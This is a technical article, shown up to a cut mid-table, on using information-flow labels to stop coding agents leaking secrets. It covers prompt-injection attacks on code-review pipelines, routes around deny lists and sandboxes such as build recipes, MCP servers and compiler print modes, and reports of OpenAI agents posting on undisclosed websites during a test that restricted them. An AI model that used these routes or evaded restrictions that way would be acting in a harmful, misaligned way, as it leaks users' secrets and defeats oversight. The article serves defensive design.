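# Tracking derived data across files and processes to stop AI agents leaking secrets

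## Coding agents, secrets and the ways a secret leaves a machine

Information-flow control is a family of security techniques that allow or refuse an operation based on where its data came from, not only on who is asking for which file. Operating-system researchers developed it well before language models existed. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions on a computer and other software carries them out. An agent that is allowed to read a password file can copy a password into a second file, encode it or include it in a summary, and a rule about the original file does not cover these copies. Information-flow control attaches a label to the protected data and to whatever that data influences, so a monitor can still recognise a copy when it is about to leave the machine.

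A secret here is a short value that gives access to something: a password, an API key (the string a program presents to use an online service) or a token. Agents hold secrets because their tasks require them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, spent six months on a range of agents and found tokens stored in plain text in configuration files, code repositories, environment variables and the shell's record of past commands.

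Cleaning up after a leak is a poor substitute for preventing it, because an attacker can use a leaked secret within minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026. An attacker's agent searched public code on the hosting site GitHub, found a leaked application secret, signed in with it, and began pulling data from a cloud store of further secrets five minutes after the search had started. Fixing a secret leaked in a public repository takes a median of 94 days, according to a figure from Verizon's 2025 data-breach report cited by Sonar, which sells secret scanners. Deleting the leaked value does not help much. In a controlled test by the security company GitGuardian, an agent recovered a key that a developer had removed in the next revision, because the project's history still contained it.

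### How a coding agent acts on a computer

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the software around the model that keeps the session going, routes its requests to tools and returns the results. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, describes the cycle similarly. The harness assembles the model context, the text the model receives at that step: the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model answers with text that may contain a tool call, a request to run something. The harness runs it, adds the output to the context and asks the model again, until the task is complete.

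Some tools are narrow, such as one that reads a file. The shell is much broader because it runs whatever program a command names. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* documents this difference for the agents that GitLab's own tools run on a developer's machine. Their file tools stay inside the project and skip anything on its ignore list, which lists the files that the version-control program Git leaves out of the shared history. Their shell commands can reach every file, including ignored ones. Developers normally put password files on the ignore list, so an agent that cannot open such a file with its file tools can still print it with a shell command.

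Once a shell command starts, the rest happens in the operating system. A process is a running program with its own memory. A file is stored data with a name, and it remains after the process that wrote it ends. To use the disk or the network, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. System calls can open a file, write bytes or set up a network connection, through which the process exchanges data with a program elsewhere.

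A process usually creates another in two steps. It calls fork to make a copy of itself, and the copy calls exec to replace its program with another. The new process, called the child, inherits some of its parent's state, including environment variables, which are named text values that often include passwords. Processes can also pass data through a pipe, a channel in the kernel that sends one program's output to another's input without using a file on disk.

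Suppose the model proposes `cat .env`, which prints the file `.env`. The harness forks, and the copy execs a shell. The shell starts `cat`, which opens the file, reads it and writes the text into a pipe. The harness reads the text from the other end and adds it to the model context. A command that runs a project's tests can start a long chain of child processes, each able to open files and make connections, while the harness has only the command line and the text that came back. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent running a script it wrote earlier. A check on tool calls covers the request to run the script but misses what the script does.

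### A running example

A developer asks an agent to find out why a web application's tests fail. The project keeps its settings in `.env`, a plain text file, and one line holds the password for a database on another machine. Four things then happen.

1. The agent prints `.env` through the shell, and the password enters the model context.
2. The agent writes a temporary report, `/tmp/report.txt`, about the faulty configuration. Some of what it read goes into the report, the password included.
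3. Later, a separate command starts a script, `send.py`, which reads the report and contacts an outside host.
4. The project's tests read `.env` and use the password to connect to the database, as they have to.

`send.py` never opens `.env`, so forbidding it to do so changes nothing. Cutting off the network for any process that has opened `.env` would block the legitimate tests and still let `send.py` through. The script and the tests both hold the same password and both make a connection. To distinguish them, a monitor needs a record that the report derives from `.env` and a rule that allows this password to be sent to the database.

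Developers already write rules of this kind. Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their agents, and one of the representative statements they list is "Data read from .env must not reach the network." Taken literally, this rule would forbid the tests as well. Of the 1,361 rules they extracted, 16 percent depended on the order of events or on the origin of data across several operations, and 81 percent of the projects had at least one such rule. Many of these rules concern the order of work, such as running tests before saving a change, so the figures are better evidence of the need to remember earlier events than of anything specific to secrets.

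How good the monitor has to be depends on why the agent put the password in the report. The agent may have been careless, it may have been steered by text someone else wrote, or it may have been trying to leak the password.

### Leaks in the course of ordinary work

The simplest recent case involved only the first step of the example. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality-assurance engineer had a coding assistant review proposed changes to a program, which required one GitLab access token. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for an internal personnel system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, it fetched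 all of the computer's environment variables instead. The account comes from the security company NordLayer, whose own monitoring product observed the sessions, and TechRadar does not date them. It is credible because the leak requires nothing unusual. Whatever an agent reads goes into the model's context, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, that context has left the machine.

Controlled tests show the same carelessness in agents that otherwise do their tasks well. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore gave three unnamed models 12 office and programming tasks with no attacker present. One task was to move build settings from a private repository to a public template, with deployment tokens and server keys embedded in the files. Two of the models met every criterion for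 doing this task correctly, but across the three models, only 0 to 10 percent of runs met every safety criterion. The measure is strict because a single lapse fails the run. A language model did the grading. The results also varied a lot by task. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model had no safety failures in 60 runs in Singapore's own test setup.

Derived data also turns up in less obvious places than reports, such as settings files. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command. If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files. Claude co-authored the change that exposed the secrets in 539 of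 the 1,105 repositories where real secrets had leaked this way. Scanners that search for the typical shape of a key mostly miss these secrets, because a password typed into a command looks like any other word, but tracking the password with a label would not depend on its shape.

The route a secret takes out of a machine can look just as harmless. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, agents that had no command for attaching pictures to a private code review put them in public repositories and linked to them. The agents already used GitHub for their work, so a list of approved hosts would probably have allowed the uploads there.

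Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, sent data to the company in two separate ways that press summaries tend to conflate. In July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, recorded the traffic of version 0.2.93 on test projects containing fake secrets. When the agent read a `.env` file, it sent the contents to xAI unredacted. Separately, the program uploaded the whole repository, including its history, regardless of which files the agent had read. It did this even when the agent was told to reply "OK" and open no files, and cereblab recovered from the upload a marker in a file the agent had never opened.

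The claim that Grok Build uploaded whole repositories therefore holds for files that Git tracks. The `.env` files in cereblab's tests were tracked, which good practice forbids, and cereblab made no claim about ignored ones. The Hacker News (2026) later reported that an ignored, never-committed file stayed out of the upload. In the running example, an ignored `.env` would therefore have stayed out of the repository upload, but presumably would still have reached xAI once the agent printed it. Cereblab also did not show that xAI trained models on the data. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (14 July 2026) reports that the company promised to delete what the tool had collected. The company also disabled the upload through a server-side change, but The Hacker News notes that the code was still present in version 0.2.99 and that xAI had given no reason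 for the practice. The repository upload did not depend on any choice by the model, so a monitor that watches only the model's tool calls would have missed it. This is a good reason to monitor the harness too.

In all of these cases, nobody disguises the secret. A defence against carelessness has to follow plain copies through files and programs without interfering with legitimate work, or developers will turn it off. It can also safely explain a refusal, since an agent trying to do its job can use the explanation to find an acceptable way to do it.

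### Agents that follow planted text

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists repositories, outside data sources and tool output among the places it can appear. Code review on public projects is especially exposed because strangers can propose changes, and an agent may read their description before a person does.

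In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported tests of such review pipelines by Elad Meged of Novee Security. He ran the tests on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories, with configurations the companies ship or recommend. In Anthropic's pipeline, one step approved a command because it looked harmless, and another published the output by default, which exposed secrets publicly. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told the outlet. Anthropic fixed each hole he reported, and he then found another way through.

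The article relies on Meged's account, but there is little doubt that the weaknesses were real, because Anthropic paid him bounties over several rounds and Google issued an advisory with the highest severity score. The weaknesses differed, and the article reports leaked secrets only for Anthropic's pipeline. Google's tool failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set, and in OpenAI's, one stage could leave behind material that the next stage trusted.

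In Anthropic's case, the sink (the operation through which data reaches someone outside) was a public comment. Watching `send.py` and its connection is therefore not enough in the running example, because the agent could put the password in a reply on a page it is allowed to write to. Similarly, where network limits kept NVIDIA's testers from sending credentials out directly, they could often persuade the agent to print the credentials in the chat.

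An attacker who writes the instructions also chooses the encoding, destination and timing, and can try again after each failure. Relying on the model to refuse is weak protection. NVIDIA reports that its team reliably defeated both warnings in the prompt and second models used to judge the first. A defence therefore needs rules that planted text cannot change, and it must check the data again before releasing it, however harmless the earlier steps looked. The attacker's one constraint is that the data must arrive somewhere he can read it.

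### Agents that look for a way out themselves

The hardest case is an agent that tries to get data past a restriction without any outsider prompting it. The evidence is recent and mostly concerns things other than passwords. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that a model trained for long tasks had shown failures in internal use that earlier tests had not caught, and that the company had paused access. It partly blamed persistence, which gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, outside investigators then found that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on more than 10 previously undisclosed websites during a test that restricted them from posting on the web. OpenAI had acknowledged only one site, a German wiki, when Axios published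 *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* on 10 September 2026.

These reports describe agents trying to cheat on a test, not leaking a user's credentials. But an agent that will search for a forgotten wiki to post a message could also post a password there, and it is hard to say how often one would.

Zheng and colleagues design their system for an agent that may be compromised. A privileged process loads the safety rules into the kernel before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but cannot loosen those rules. A rule can also kill the offending process before it can try another channel. The explanation that helps a careless agent is a liability here, because a determined agent can learn from it which route is closed. Such an agent could also leak the password without copying it, by conveying it a little at a time through the timing of permitted actions.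 Zheng and colleagues do not claim that their system stops this kind of side channel.

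## What a per-file permission decides, and what it cannot

The protections that coding agents ship with are mostly forms of access control. An access-control decision has three inputs. The subject is the process making the request, which usually runs under some user's account. The object is the thing requested, such as a file, and the operation is the use requested, such as reading or writing. A monitor compares the request with a policy and answers on the spot:

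decide(subject, object, operation) → allow or refuse

A per-file permission check does not consider what a process has done before. A process that read a password a minute ago gets the same answer as it would have got before reading it, unless someone has changed the policy in between. Information-flow control also considers the labels of the data involved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys both approaches and treats them as separate families, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to someone. It also describes intermediate systems that check each new tool call against a history of the agent's earlier calls. Those systems can only take account of the calls they observe.

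### What each mechanism can name

A policy can treat two cases differently only if its rules can express the difference between them. The mechanisms around a coding agent vary a good deal in which differences their rules can express.

| Mechanism | What a rule can name | What the rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| User account | An account, and the files open to it | Every process under that account |
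| Container | An account, and the folders visible inside | Every process in the container |
| Harness permission rules | A tool, a pattern in a command's text, a path | Tool calls, before they run |
| Landlock (Linux) | Paths, network ports, some contact between processes | A process and its children |
| seccomp (Linux) | System calls | A process and its children |
| AppArmor (Linux) | A program, by its path, and what it may do | Processes running that program |
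| Network proxy | A host name | Connections from sandboxed commands |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the developer's own permissions, so user accounts do little to restrict them. A container limits which files the agent can see, but it has to include the project folder, which contains `.env`.

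The harness's permission rules cover the most tools but check the least about what each one does. According to *Sandboxing*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program checks its rules before any tool runs, including the shell, file readers and web fetchers. It checks the request, not what the resulting process does.

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a command and on every process the command starts. On Linux, developers usually assemble one from parts. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built one for agent commands. Landlock enforces its fixed rules about paths and ports, and seccomp blocks system calls that Landlock does not cover. Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that seccomp gives no easy access to the path of the file a system call acts on. The Linux sandbox in the coding tool Cursor therefore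 finds every forbidden file before a command starts and puts an unreadable copy in its place, which is the slowest part of the setup. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt system can filter file operations by path as they happen.

AppArmor is the exception in the table because its rules can apply to specific programs. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a profile that attaches to bubblewrap, the program that builds Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, but not to the commands run inside the sandbox. Installing such a profile requires administrator rights. A harness can easily imitate it by looking for a program's name in the command, but Wang and Zheng treat a match only as a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it.

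The network proxy controls the last step before data leaves. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the program supplies, and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for data to leave. The screenshots that agents posted to public repositories are consistent with that warning. None of the controls in the table can identify where a piece of data came from.

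### How a permitted copy gets past the rule

In the running example, the password leaves the machine through four permitted operations.

1. The agent may read `.env`.
2. The agent may write `/tmp/report.txt`.
3. `send.py` may read `/tmp/report.txt`.
4. `send.py` may connect to an outside host.

The policy on `.env` applies only at step 1. A new file gets its permissions from the process that creates it and the folder it is in, regardless of what that process read earlier, so the report has the permissions of an ordinary temporary file. The password can therefore leak even if the monitor checks every operation correctly.

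Stopping this with permissions alone means withdrawing one of the four permissions. An agent that may not write files cannot do much programming, and cutting off the network also stops the tests from running. Forbidding `send.py` to read the report requires already knowing that this report contains a password.

Splitting a task into stages helps in some cases. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can join the stages with pipes and give each its own limits, so that one stage reads private data without network access and another has network access but receives only what comes through the pipe. The agent could diagnose the faulty settings in a stage without network access. But the tests need the password and the network in the same stage, and something still has to decide what may pass through the pipe. Wang and Zheng concede that confining a single process cannot separate private data, untrusted text and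 outside communication, because a legitimate step often needs all three.

They also show why one fixed set of permissions suits an agent's task badly, even when no secrets are involved. Installing a project's packages requires network access and write access to the package folder, but the tests that follow should have neither. The kernel can observe when the test program starts, but a static list of permissions for the whole command cannot end access at that point. They therefore let the harness tighten the limits during the run. The policy can then depend on what has already happened, but it still doesn't track where data went.

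Attacks on real products suggest that the distinction matters. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) sorted 11 attacks by the security principles each one violated. For attacks that took secrets or data through the coding agents Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, they mark a failure of secure information flow but no failure of complete mediation (the principle that a system checks every access to every object). However, they also mark a failure of least privilege in all three, because the agents had more access than the task required. Tighter permissions might therefore have prevented some of these losses without tracking derived data.

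### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes how a program can leak data even when permissions are correct. A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on his own confidential data, and Lampson assumes that the service can reach only what the customer has granted. "Even when all unauthorized access has been prevented," he writes, the service may still pass the customer's data to the service's owner. The customer will generally have no sign of this, whereas if the service computes a wrong answer, he at least has that answer as evidence.

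Lampson's examples start with files. The service can write the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory, or it can create a temporary file and grant the owner access, so that he can read it before the service finishes and the file disappears. Creating temporary files is legitimate, and Lampson says forbidding it would unreasonably constrain what a service can compute. `/tmp/report.txt` is the temporary-file example with an agent in place of the service. Later examples on his list need no copy of the data. For instance, a service can encode data in the size of its bill.

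Lampson then argues that a program is confined if it keeps no memory between calls and is totally isolated, meaning it calls no other program. He considers the isolation rule quite impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak. He replaces it with a rule he calls transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. Systems that pass a label from a process to its children apply the same idea.

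A coding agent is poorly suited to confinement by these standards. It has memory by design, because the model context carries what the agent read at one step into all later steps. It also calls other programs constantly, and the developer wants many of those programs to have effects outside the sandbox.

### Denying the read

When neither the agent nor any process it starts needs a file, denying read access is the right solution and takes less work than any tracking. For example, an agent that adjusts the layout of a web page has no use for the database password, and if the password never enters the model's context, there are no copies to track.

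Developers usually express such a ban in an ignore file, which lists paths the agent should leave alone. Cursor's *Ignore files* says that Cursor ignores `.env` files by default and blocks the agent from accessing ignored files. It also warns that these files may still be accessible to terminal commands and to tools the agent uses through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs.

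In mid-2026, Cursor's staff clarified in the forum thread *Documentation feedback* that the sandbox does apply the ignore list to terminal commands, provided they run inside the sandbox. The thread *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* adds that the project must also be a Git repository, because without one the search for matching files could extend over a whole home directory. The staff acknowledged that the documentation did not make this clear. In a folder without Git, a developer can add `secret.txt` to the ignore list, see the agent's file tool refuse to read it, and get no warning that a sandboxed shell command will print it. The customer who found this asked for the sandbox to fail with an error instead, which seems right for a security feature.

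GitHub's Copilot has had a wider gap in its version of an ignore list, called content exclusion. As late as August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* noted that neither the command-line agent nor agent mode in code editors supported it. On 2 September, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced support in the command-line agent and the Copilot app. The announcement does not mention agent mode in editors or specify whether exclusions apply to shell commands.

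Copilot's exclusions have two other documented limits. First, GitHub says they do not apply to symbolic links, which are files that point to another file. This can be fixed. Docker's agent tools resolve such links before comparing a path with the ignore list, so using a different path to the same file does not bypass the list. Second, Copilot may still receive information from an excluded file through the editor, such as the types and definitions it displays for code elsewhere in the project. The editor derives this information from the file and passes it to the model, and an ignore list has no entry for it because the information is not itself a file.

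By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the whole computer except for denied directories, and if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the command without it. Who can loosen a rule also depends on where the rule is set. According to a University of Vermont guide, the university's users cannot override an administrator's deny rule in Claude Code's permission system, but they can widen what the sandbox may read.

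Vendors can close most of these gaps with better engineering. Denying the read also fails when the agent does not need the file but a program it starts does, as with the tests in the running example, and this problem is harder to fix.

### A compiler that must read what the agent must not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a fluid-flow simulation program. The agent edits the program, builds it, reads the compiler's error messages and corrects its edits. Such programs commonly combine an open-source base with a research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. Those models can be unpublished intellectual property, and some are under licences that let the group publish results but not the algorithms.

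If the agent reads the files that hold the models, their contents go to the language model's provider as part of the transcript. If the compiler cannot read them, the program does not build. So Roy wanted a rule that the compiler may read the files and the agent may not. "The agent" here includes the language model's context, the file tools, the shell and its descendant processes, and any helper program that can pass text to the language model. He made one exception, allowing the agent to see the output of an ordinary build even though an error message could quote a line from a protected file.

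None of his enforcement mechanisms could express this rule. The agent and the compiler run under the same user account in the same container, and the compiler is a child of the agent's own shell. Their reads look identical at the file, but differ in why the file is opened and where the bytes go afterwards. A plain-language instruction file can state the full rule but cannot enforce it.

Roy listed fifteen routes by which the protected text could reach the model context and worked out which mechanisms in his configuration would block each one. The container blocks none, because the files have to be visible inside it. The permission rules and the sandbox both block two routes, a plain read by a standard command and a read by a program that re-encodes the bytes as text. The sandbox alone blocks seven more, in which the command contains no program name for the permission rules to match, uses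 a path other than the protected one, or calls the reading program by a name the rules don't list. The permission rules alone block one, the agent's built-in file reader, which runs outside the sandbox.

Neither mechanism refuses the remaining five:

- a build recipe that reads the file under a build target the rules allow;
- an MCP server that reads the file for the agent;
- a script that the harness runs automatically at fixed points in its work;
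- the version-control program, which can print an earlier revision of the file;
- the compiler itself, in a mode that prints its input.

This classification shows what the rules can express, not how often an attack would succeed. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, the ones that both mechanisms cover, against decoy files, and the system refused both on the first attempt. He classified the other thirteen from the rule set, the vendor's documentation and the way shells behave, and no second person checked the result. He reasonably chose not to run them, because a success against the real files would itself have been a disclosure, and a failure would have tested only one spelling of one command. He assumed an ordinary user who cannot change the harness or load a security policy into the kernel, and he did not assume a hostile agent.

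Four of the five open routes look repairable. NVIDIA's team recommends putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, including MCP start-up scripts and the scripts a harness runs automatically. A project can also keep build recipes out of the agent's reach and protected files out of the version history the agent can see. These changes are somewhat inconvenient, but none requires a new kind of rule. The fifth route, through the compiler, is different because the leak uses the same permission that the build needs.

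### What the deny list cost

Roy's records also show how a list of forbidden commands grows. Over five weeks he protected the same two paths, and four revisions took the list from 14 rules to 488, then 540, 556 and 586. The number of distinct command names rose from 10 to 128, 141 and 145, and then stopped. The last revision suggests that the list was still incomplete when the names stopped increasing. It added 30 rules and no new names, because fifteen commands already on the list had been blocked for the protected directory but not for the single protected file. Each rule pairs one command with one target, so the rule language cannot require two targets to get the same protection. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory, which fixes that mistake. Adding more names would not have closed the compiler route, because the build needs the compiler and so the list cannot forbid it.

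The rules also interfered with ordinary work. In seven weeks of sessions, from June to the end of July 2026, Roy counted 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the harness refused the whole line because one part matched a rule. In a typical case, a clean rebuild, a rule against deletion also stopped the compile that followed. Roy classed only four of the 64 refusals as concerning protected files, but this is a lower bound because the sorting procedure considered that category last. Another 28 concerned the limits of where the agent could work, 26 concerned destructive commands, five were deliberate tests of a boundary, and one fitted no category.

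Roy warns that these counts cannot be used to calculate a rate, and the sample contains only refused commands, so it omits refusals by the built-in file tools. Still, the counts illustrate the mismatch well. The rules needed to control the opening of a file, but they acted on a line of text that might open several files or none.

### Rules that can name the program

Roy's negative result applies to the tools an ordinary user has, but access control in general can depend on which program is reading the file. Roy traces this idea to type enforcement, which W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain described in 1985. They assign each running program to a domain and each file to a type, and a table lists what every domain may do to every type. Anything missing from the table is refused, whereas a deny list permits whatever its author forgot. SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, works this way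 and can move a process into a new domain when it starts a particular program. An administrator could give the protected files a type that the compiler's domain can read and the agent's domain cannot.

Security researchers call the wider family purpose-based access control, in which the decision depends on what the access is for. Roy takes from Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li three ways to learn the purpose: ask the requester, register an application for a fixed purpose, or infer it. Asking requires complete trust in the requester, and an instruction file has the same weakness. Registration suits programs that do one thing, but a build does many. Inference is hard to do accurately. Byun and Li proposed checking the declared purpose against something the requester does not control, but the agent writes the whole command line, so every attribute the harness inspects comes from the agent.

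A kernel policy doesn't need to rely on the command line, because the kernel can detect which program opened the file. But the agent could still learn the file's contents through the compiler, because it decides when the compiler runs and with which options, and it reads what the compiler prints. In 1988, Norm Hardy called this kind of problem the confused deputy, in which a trusted program uses its own authority to do something for an untrusted program that the untrusted program is not allowed to do itself.

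### Why inherited labels do not solve it

Labels that pass from parent to child process record the ancestry that a path rule misses, but a rule that uses them can still break a build. Roy considers the system of Zheng and colleagues, which tracks labels across an agent's whole process tree. It is easy to write a rule there that stops any process with the agent's label from opening the protected files. But when the agent starts the compiler, the compiler inherits that label, so the kernel denies it access to the files and the build fails.

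An exception for the compiler lets the build work again but also reopens the leak, because the agent can use the exception by starting the compiler itself. A sound exception would have to depend on something the agent cannot bring about by starting a program. Roy found no such exception in the systems he surveyed.

Labelling the data instead of the process moves the problem to the check on outgoing data. Suppose the protected files carry a label, any process may read them, and the system checks labels only when data is sent to the model provider. When the compiler reads those files, it acquires the label, as do its error messages and the program it builds. The check must then block all the error messages the harness collects, even one about a missing bracket in the agent's own code. The agent cannot see why its build failed, which defeats the purpose of using it. If the policy instead allows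 compiler output without inspection, it also allows whatever the compiler's printing mode outputs from the protected files.

Permission to open a file does not determine which parts of the build's output may reach the agent, so somebody has to decide that separately. Roy concludes that the build's reply needs a filter. He considers running the build under a separate account that accepts only the name of a code revision and returns a filtered answer, which would make the filter the actual security control. A reply of "pass" or "fail" reveals little but leaves the agent unable to correct its edits, while one that includes the error message can reveal a protected line. The compiled program also contains information, at least the models' numerical constants, even after the developer strips out names and debugging data.

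Roy still lets the agent run the compiler and accepts that its output may quote lines from his files. This is tolerable for him because an occasional line from a long physical model reveals only a small part of it. The tests in the running example work the same way: the agent starts them and reads their output, and they must open `.env`. But the risk is greater there, because a careless test may print its settings when a database connection fails. The password takes up one line, so a filter that misses that line leaks the entire secret.

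## Labels and the rules by which they spread

A monitor can distinguish `send.py` from the tests by their labels. In its simplest form, a label is a set of tags, each standing for one source. Let the tag `env` stand for the file `.env`, and let S(x) be the label of a process or file x. Then S(`.env`) = {env}, and a file that no protected source has influenced has the empty label {}.

Comparing two labels shows whether data may move. Data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B if A ⊆ B, which means that the place accepts every tag on the data. Derived data gets the tags of everything that went into it. If z derives from x and y, then

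S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)

Suppose a file containing a password has the tag `env` and a file of salaries has the tag `pay`. A summary of both files gets the label {env, pay} and may go only to a destination that accepts both tags. Neither {env} nor {pay} contains the other, so data from one file may not go to a destination that accepts only the other file's tag.

Designers of AI agents now use the same algebra. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give any text that a language model generates the combined label of all its inputs. Some of their labels list permitted readers instead of sources, and these combine by intersection rather than union. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

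### Bell, LaPadula and Denning

The rules for comparing labels predate the general theory. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the MITRE Corporation described a system for computers that hold classified files, in which each file and process has a level such as confidential, secret or top secret. A process may read only files at or below its own level ("no read up") and write only to files at or above it ("no write down").

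Ordinary file permissions have nothing like the write rule, so they leave confidentiality to the discretion of the process, as Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues put it in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, replaced the military levels with any set of security classes. Her model has a relation between classes, "may flow to", and an operator that gives the class of a result from the classes of its inputs. She argued that these have to form a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a lowest class that both may flow into. Most of her argument consists of showing that any other arrangement would contradict itself:

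- If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must be allowed to flow from A to C, because a program can move it there in two steps anyway.
- If a program may store a + b in c, it must be allowed to store a there too. Otherwise it could set b to zero and get a into c by adding.
- If a and b may each flow into c separately, their combination must be allowed there, because a program could copy both into variables of c's class and combine them afterwards.

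Sets of tags meet these conditions, with inclusion as the relation and union as the operator. In Denning's example of medical, financial and criminal records, a file that combines two kinds needs a class that contains both. Because of the first condition, a sequence of operations respects the relation if each operation does, so the monitor can check operations one at a time without predicting what a program will do next. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, presents Denning's axioms as a theoretical foundation for Bell and LaPadula's model, though the model came first.

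### Secrecy labels and integrity labels

The labels so far have been secrecy labels, which limit where data may go. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) presents Flume, an extension to Linux that gives every process a secrecy label and an integrity label. The integrity label limits what data may influence.

Their integrity example is an administrator, Charlie, who edits the script that controls which programs start with full privileges. He worries that a tampered editor or library might change the script behind his back. So he requires a tag v, meaning "vendor-certified", on any process that modifies the script, and a process with v may read only files that have v. An integrity tag is a certificate, and derived data keeps only the certificates that all its inputs had:

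I(z) = I(x) ∩ I(y)

One uncertified library is therefore enough to disqualify the editor.

Secrets need secrecy labels because an integrity label can stop planted text from steering the agent, but a careless agent can leak a password without reading any planted text. In the design that Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of two policies. "Trusted action" permits a call if the agent decided on it without the influence of untrusted data, while "permitted flow" permits sending data only if every recipient may read it. An agent that has read only the developer's own files could therefore send the password to a stranger under the trusted-action policy. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they defend against prompt injection and assume that the planning model is trustworthy, but it would not have helped in the careless leaks described earlier.

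Putting secrecy and trustworthiness on one scale can lose information when data is combined. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) illustrates labels for agents with a chain that runs from untrusted through internal to confidential. If an agent combines a stranger's web page with a confidential file, the result is labeled confidential, and the label does not record that a stranger influenced it. Separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness would record both facts.

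### The propagation rules

Every propagation rule ensures that the label of the data's source is contained in the label of its destination. When an operation would break that relation, the monitor can refuse the operation or enlarge the destination's label. The following rules enlarge the label. The arrow means "becomes".

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Process p reads file f | S(p) ← S(p) ∪ S(f) |
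| Process p writes file f | S(f) ← S(f) ∪ S(p) |
| Process p forks a child c | S(c) ← S(p) |
| Process p execs the program in file g | S(p) ← S(p) ∪ S(g) |
| Process p sends data to process q | S(q) ← S(q) ∪ S(p) |
| Process p sends data to an outside destination d | allow only if S(p) ⊆ S(d) |

A forked child copies its parent's memory, so it also gets the parent's label. A process keeps its label after an exec because its command-line arguments and environment variables carry over to the new program. It also takes on the label of the file it reads the new program from. For example, a script that the agent wrote after reading a password may contain the password, so any process that runs the script gets the script's label.

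The system has to block data that an outside destination's label doesn't permit. If it enlarged the destination's label to fit the data instead, it would never block anything. Denning makes the same point about people, noting that if users' labels rose with what they read, someone without clearance could gain it by opening a top-secret file. The system also has to check every transmission, because otherwise a process could open its connection first, then read the password and send it.

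Order also matters, because a file the agent writes before it reads `.env` keeps its empty label. Designers must choose whether a file's label can shrink when a process replaces the file's contents. In some of the systems Denning surveys, a label never shrinks, even if harmless data replaces everything in the file. Another mechanism lets the label shrink in that case, which is more convenient but requires the monitor to verify that none of the old contents remain.

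The write rule is easy to get wrong for files that already exist. ADEPT-50, a system from the late 1960s, raised a process's label as the process opened files. But Denning concluded from the published description that a process with top-secret clearance could still write into an existing file of a lower class, whatever it had read. In the running example, an agent could exploit the same mistake by creating an empty report before it opens `.env`.

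### The running example, event by event

The table below follows the password from `.env` to the refused connection. It assumes that the policy allows data tagged `env` to go to the language model's provider, since otherwise the harness could not continue after the agent prints the file. It also assumes that the developer restarts the agent before `send.py` runs, so that only the report can carry the label across the restart. A dash means that the process or file does not exist at that point. The table omits the shell between the harness and the commands.

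| Event | `.env` | Harness | `cat` | Report | `send.py` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer starts the agent | {env} | {} | – | – | – |
| The harness forks, and the child execs `cat` | {env} | {} | {} | – | – |
| `cat` reads `.env` | {env} | {} | {env} | – | – |
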